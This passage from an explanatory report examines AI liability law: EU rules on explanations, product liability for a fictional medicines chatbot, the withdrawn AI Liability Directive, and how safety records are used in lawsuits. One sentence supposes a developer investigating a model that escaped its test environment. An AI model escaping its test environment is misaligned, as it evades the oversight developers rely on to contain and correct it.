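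The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often don't. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those until December 2027, so applicants may struggle to use it before then. The explanation comes from the employer, who may know little about how the software works. An applicant would learn why the employer rejected their application, but not that the software had also rejected 59 other disabled people. Article 86 doesn't entitle the applicant to a new decision.

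Some people can already get an explanation of automated decisions about them under the GDPR. An Austrian woman was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

### Product liability in the EU

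The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

The developer of the fictional medicines assistant released it knowing that about four dangerous answers a day would get past the filter. Suppose a patient in Dublin follows one of those answers and spends a week in hospital.

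The patient first has to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a copy of the conversation and the hospital's notes. A court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test results and the signed approval of the remaining risk. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

The court presumes that the assistant was defective if the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, or if the patient shows that the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

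The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that member states may restrict. This defence would fail here because the developer's own pharmacists had found the dangerous answers before release. The developer's tolerance of ten hospital admissions a year would not settle whether the product was defective, since the test is the safety that people are entitled to expect.

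The developer's best argument may be that the harm came from information. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's answer resembles the health tip in some ways, but the software that produced it is a product. Courts will have to decide whether that resemblance matters more than the software's status as a product, much as American judges are deciding whether chatbot output is protected speech.

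The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination, damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the disabled applicants or Holmen.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people bringing fault-based claims under national law, including for discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with such claims therefore depend on each country's ordinary rules of evidence, with some help from data protection and equality law.

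### What internal records do in court

The documents that good governance produces can help either side in court. A company accused of negligence can use test results, risk assessments and audit reports to show that it took care. Such evidence is less useful under strict liability, where a careful company can still lose, although it may help the company rebut a claim that the product was defective.

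The same documents can show that the company knew about a danger. OpenAI offers more than 1,800 refusals as evidence that its safeguards worked, but a plaintiff could argue that each refusal was a reason to look at the account again. In the October suits, attorneys general rely on whistleblowers and other internal critics to argue that OpenAI should have known its products were dangerous.

Under California law, a jury can generally award punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved in the misconduct or approved it. The allegation that Altman ratified the decision not to call the police may therefore affect the amount of damages as well as blame. The rule also puts companies in an awkward position, because governance advice is to send serious decisions to senior people and record who made them.

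Older cases give companies some reason to worry that their risk assessments will be used against them. In a 1981 case over a fire in a Ford Pinto, a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, partly because Ford had known about the danger and the modest cost of fixing it. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. The manager who accepted 7.3 hospital admissions a year for the medicines assistant did what NIST and ISO recommend, but a plaintiff's lawyer would want to show the jury the manager's signature.

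Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed people who deal with cyberattacks and found that lawyers try to keep investigators' findings out of later lawsuits. They often restrict what investigators write down or who can read it, and sometimes tell them not to produce a final report. As a result, the engineers who have to fix the problem may never see the findings. The study concerns computer security, but a developer investigating a model that escaped its test environment would face much the same choice between limiting its legal exposure and informing its engineers.

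This advice has limits. Involving a lawyer doesn't make every document confidential. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report on its data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway. SB 53 and the EU's code also require some records, whatever a company's lawyers prefer. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so a company can fix a fault without admitting it. No comparable general rule protects warnings written before an accident, which are the documents safety staff most need to feel free to write.

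A careful company that keeps fewer records also has less evidence of that care to show a jury. OpenAI can say how often ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's requests only because it kept her conversations. It then asked the court to seal them.
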